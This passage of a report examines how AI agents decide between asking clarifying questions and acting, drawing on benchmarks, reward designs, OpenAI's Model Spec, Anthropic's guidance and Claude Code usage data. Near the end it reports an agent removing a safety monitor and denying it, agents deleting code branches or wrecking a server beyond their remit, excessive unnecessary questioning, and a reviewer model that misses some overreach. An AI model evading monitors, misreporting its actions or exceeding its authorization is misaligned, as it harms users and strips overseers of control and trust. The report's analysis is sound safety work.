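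Li's team wrote 4,320 puzzles of this kind, and in half of them the right choice was to act. GPT-6 Astra made the wrong choice in 303 of those 2,160 puzzles (14%), but in only 18 of the 2,160 where it should have asked or proposed a change (0.8%). Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 errors (22%) in the first group and 83 (4%) in the second. Both models were good at recognizing when they needed to ask or propose a change, but they often did so when they could simply have acted.

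Clearer instructions reduced these errors. On half of the puzzles, the researchers specified what an answer should contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as which actions would work under each possible preference. The share of correct choices rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and from 85.7% to 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The specification alone accounted for about 40% of the improvement for GPT-6 Astra and more than half for Claude Sonnet 5. The rest of the improvement suggests that models benefit from working out what they would do after each possible reply from the user before deciding whether to ask.

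### Why the studies disagree

The studies partly disagree because they give agents different opportunities to make mistakes. Every HiL-Bench task requires several questions, so an agent can't pass without asking. In half of Li's puzzles, the agent should act without asking, and any unnecessary question counts as an error, even if it would barely bother the user.

The tests also differ in how visible the uncertainty is. Li's puzzles state the possible preferences and list asking as a permitted response. In HiL-Bench, the agent has to discover the uncertainty while doing other work. The software around a model also affects whether it asks. Scale AI, the company behind HiL-Bench, found that agent products with built-in tools for asking questions seldom used them, sometimes because the software discouraged or prevented questions once the agent finished planning.

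An agent can also ask too much and too little in the same task. On the HiL-Bench software tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved only 36% of the gaps, and 72% of its questions were irrelevant. Such an agent needs to get better at choosing questions, because telling it to ask more often would produce more irrelevant ones and telling it to ask less would leave more gaps unresolved.

### Training agents to choose better questions

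Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about when to ask. The researchers tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

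Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much the answer helps the model identify what the user wants:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

P is the probability the model assigns to a written description of the user's true goal, and L is the length of that description in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. The reward is positive if the user's answer raises P and negative if it lowers it. Not asking earns zero, so the model gains nothing by asking a useless question. During training, the simulated user revealed information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the model could not earn rewards with vague ones.

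Deng's team trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of other agents and tested it on 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose at first and then leveled off or fell.

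The gains are small partly because missing information caused few of the failures. For one of the five agents, supplying the user's full intentions at the start raised the success rate only from 15.4% to 18%. The method also requires the user's true goal during training, which is available for simulated users but rarely for real ones.

Information gain also differs from the value of information, because an answer can reveal a lot about the user's goal without changing what the agent should do. This reward also doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would cause, so an agent could earn as much for learning which color of label a user prefers as for learning whether to delete the user's only copy of a contract. To follow the 2023 advice, developers would have to factor the possible harm and the burden of interrupting the user into the reward.

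## How do developers build these defaults into agents, and do they hold in use?

OpenAI turned most of the 2023 advice into written rules in its Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority, which determines which one the model should follow when two conflict (OpenAI, 2025). The Spec uses "developer" for the company that builds a product on the model, which this report calls the deployer.

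| Level of a rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer |
| User | The user or the deployer, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | The user or the deployer, even just through context |

These levels partly answer the question raised in the 2023 paper about conflicting defaults, because a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. In October 2025, the main rules for unclear requests were all at root level.

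### Agreeing on a scope

The 2025 Spec required an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy". The scope states which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data accessed), and when the agent must stop and ask.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with everything booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent replies with a list: flights on the given dates, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and all reservations made within 24 hours. It also says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can correct everything in one reply, and the agent then works without further questions unless it needs to go beyond the list. A similar budget would have stopped the agent in the 2023 paper from buying a plane ticket to Japan for a cheesecake.

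A product's design can also set the scope. If a programmer has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically, the agent may edit the code without asking.

The agent had to stay within the scope even when stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's interest, and had to ask if it needed a wider one. Every scope needed a time limit, and any other agents helping with the work had to follow the same scope. OpenAI also wanted the scope recorded in a partly standardized form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that software could enforce it. A spending limit that the payment system checks still works when the model fails to apply it.

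### Side effects and unclear goals

Within the scope, the agent had to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI preferred actions the agent could undo over those the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, the agent could make a backup, try a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing), or write down what it did and how to reverse it. The 2023 paper had recommended the least disruptive action but not described these precautions.

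OpenAI's example for this rule resembles the inbox case. A user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The approved answer offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI counts starting to delete without asking as a violation.

The example is stricter than the 2023 proposal. Shavit and colleagues let an explicit instruction override a default, but here the agent questions the instruction even though the user said "deleting", because a mistake would be hard to undo. Some users will find this reassuring, while others will see no reason to repeat their request.

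Other rules in the Spec lead the agent to guess. The agent should assume that its user has the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being", which lets it skip trivial questions. This is the 2023 paper's idea of common-sense background preferences, and it has the same weakness when a user's needs are unusual. For example, a marketing researcher might need five-year-old advertisements that the average person doesn't.

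When a user's goals are unclear, the Spec also instructs agents to minimize the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. In the earlier example, the agent saw a 20% chance that the user wanted to keep messages worth 100 points. Deleting them has an expected irreversible cost of 20 points, while archiving them or doing nothing has none. The rule therefore gives the agent a reason not to delete the messages, but no reason to archive them rather than do nothing. To choose between those two, the agent still has to weigh how much each would help.

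OpenAI came closest to setting a threshold between guessing and asking, in a rule about instructions that an agent finds in files or on web pages. The agent should ignore instructions unrelated to its task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the agent should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently in its final answer. The same reasoning would suit a user's own vague request, although the model would still need a lot of judgment to decide which side effects are "serious".

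### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users and deployers can now explicitly override it.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec as a whole because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions run out, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes most of the rules as defaults that people can change, with firm limits only where needed to protect people. Giving the side-effect rule less authority fits this approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling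 and communicating side effects.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the move a demotion that made him "sad". But he also passed on an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that the move changes nothing in practice because of what users could already do.

That assessment is plausible for most requests, because the old rule already let a user agree to a side effect by including it in the scope. The change should matter when a user wants the agent to drop all precautions, for example by writing "erase the lot, no backups, don't check with me". The old root-level rule still required the agent to try to limit the damage, while the new user-level rule lets the user waive that requirement. A vague hint shouldn't be enough, because only explicit instructions override user-level rules.

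Deployers can also waive the rule. The maker of an email assistant could switch off the precautions for all its customers, some of whom would never know. This adds urgency to the 2023 paper's question of how to divide responsibility between developer and deployer.

A related rule, which stayed at root level, requires GPT (the new Spec's name for the model) to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Suspecting that the customers in a database are invented therefore doesn't justify deleting it. Mowshowitz found it odd that the rule covers only side effects, since the intended effects must be just as real.

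The revision also covers what an agent may infer from memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, and that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When a case is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

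Few people would disagree about the bank details, because changed details are a common sign of fraud and a transfer may be hard to recover. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have similarly obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The example helps an agent with a suspicious invoice more than one with 300 old messages from a pharmacy.

The new text also warns the model against deciding privately what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The sycophancy experiments with user profiles support this caution.

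Companies write these documents largely on their own. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them and listed eight open problems.

### How Anthropic approaches the same problem

Anthropic relies more on general judgment for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec.

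In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns, seek clarification or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own initiative. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, the constitution also says Claude should look for ways to ask someone questions while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This agrees with the value-of-information calculation, in which a question was worth more when the agent had no good reversible option.

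Anthropic also trains Claude on scenarios that reward it for pausing when a request is unclear. Such training can guide a model in situations that no written rule describes, but its success depends on whether the scenarios resemble real work. A model that learns to pause at obvious gaps may still miss the hidden gaps that Elfeki and colleagues built into their tasks.

Developers also build defaults into the software around the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. The user can approve a single action or allow that kind of action from then on. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan, which the user can correct before the agent changes anything.

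Approving a plan lets the user make one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones. The plan also shows how the agent understood the request while a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. An inbox plan that includes "permanently delete all shop emails older than a year" would alert most people who keep receipts. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so even after approval, the agent still needs to stop if it finds a warranty among the advertisements.

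### Why approval prompts wear out

The 2025 Model Spec shares the 2023 paper's concern about rubber-stamp approvals, warning that confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and it describes approval fatigue as a result of asking so often. The percentage alone doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most of the proposed actions may have been fine. How well the prompts protect users depends on whether the refused 7% includes the dangerous actions. Someone who refused 7% of prompts at random would stop only about 7% of the dangerous actions.

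Habituation is still a reasonable worry. If an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the user will see a dangerous one about every ten days, after roughly 1,000 harmless ones that look much like it. Each additional trivial prompt makes the important one harder to notice. The simple value-of-information calculation includes the interruption from each question but not this loss of attention to later ones.

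Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review the agent's actions and block those that go beyond what the user authorized. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower because the second sample is so small, but an unattended agent with this reviewer would still sometimes do things its user never authorized. Auto mode would be an improvement for someone who had been approving every prompt unread, but it might not be for someone who read them carefully.

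### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic studied real use of Claude Code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had completed around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a user's message.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work well for code edits, which a programmer can usually reverse, but it works badly for actions like sending an email or erasing a disk, because the interruption comes too late.

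The study's best-known result is that Claude Code asks for clarification "more than twice as often" on the most complex tasks. Retellings differ on what the comparison is with, and Anthropic made two. Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. On the most complex goals, it also asked questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it (16.4% of turns versus 7.1%, according to secondary accounts).

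The second comparison is more informative about defaults, because an agent that could detect its own uncertainty would ask more on complex tasks, where more information is likely to be missing. The comparison with people is less useful because users interrupt for many reasons, including when the agent is slow or they already have what they need.

Neither result shows that Claude asks the right questions. Anthropic cautioned that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that features such as plan mode affect how often it stops. Its breakdown of why Claude stopped supports this caution, since the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. On the HiL-Bench software tasks, most of Opus 4.6's questions were irrelevant. Judging Claude's questions would also require knowing how often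 it should have asked and didn't, which a count of questions can't show.

OpenAI has published evaluations of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but these leave out agentic settings, so users can't infer from a good score whether the model will back up a folder before emptying it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

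### Misread requests and faulty execution

An agent can delete the wrong thing because it misunderstood the user or because it made a technical mistake. The 2025 Spec listed these as separate risks. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the agent deletes every file on it. OpenAI recommended asking clarifying questions for misunderstandings and controlling side effects for technical mistakes. Mowshowitz, who would have kept the two risks separate, says the 2026 version combines them under failures that originate with GPT.

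He has a good practical reason, since the remedies are different. Anthropic's internal log of agent accidents describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared code store. Asking "Do you mean these four branches?" could have prevented that.

Asking the user a question would not have helped with a mishandled folder link. A Windows folder can contain a junction, a link that looks like an ordinary subfolder but leads to another place on the disk. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a temporary folder that contains a junction to the user's documents. If the agent's deletion method follows the link, it erases the documents too. The user and the agent both understood the request, so if the agent had asked "Shall I delete the temporary folder?", the user would have said yes.

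A backup would limit the loss if it included the linked documents, but a copy of the temporary folder alone might save only the link. A dry run could reveal the problem beforehand if it listed the real location of every file due for deletion. Software-enforced limits could also catch the problem if they prevented the agent from changing anything outside the temporary folder.

Some accidents reported by users also begin with an apparently clear request. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, the user lasertiger complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had wrecked a server it was supposed to restart. Systemd is the program that starts and manages other software on many Linux machines, and containers are packages in which applications run. The user put the loss at more than $10,000. This is one customer's account,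 but if it is accurate, asking whether the user wanted a reboot would not have prevented the damage. The agent needed permissions that let it restart the server but not destroy the software on it.
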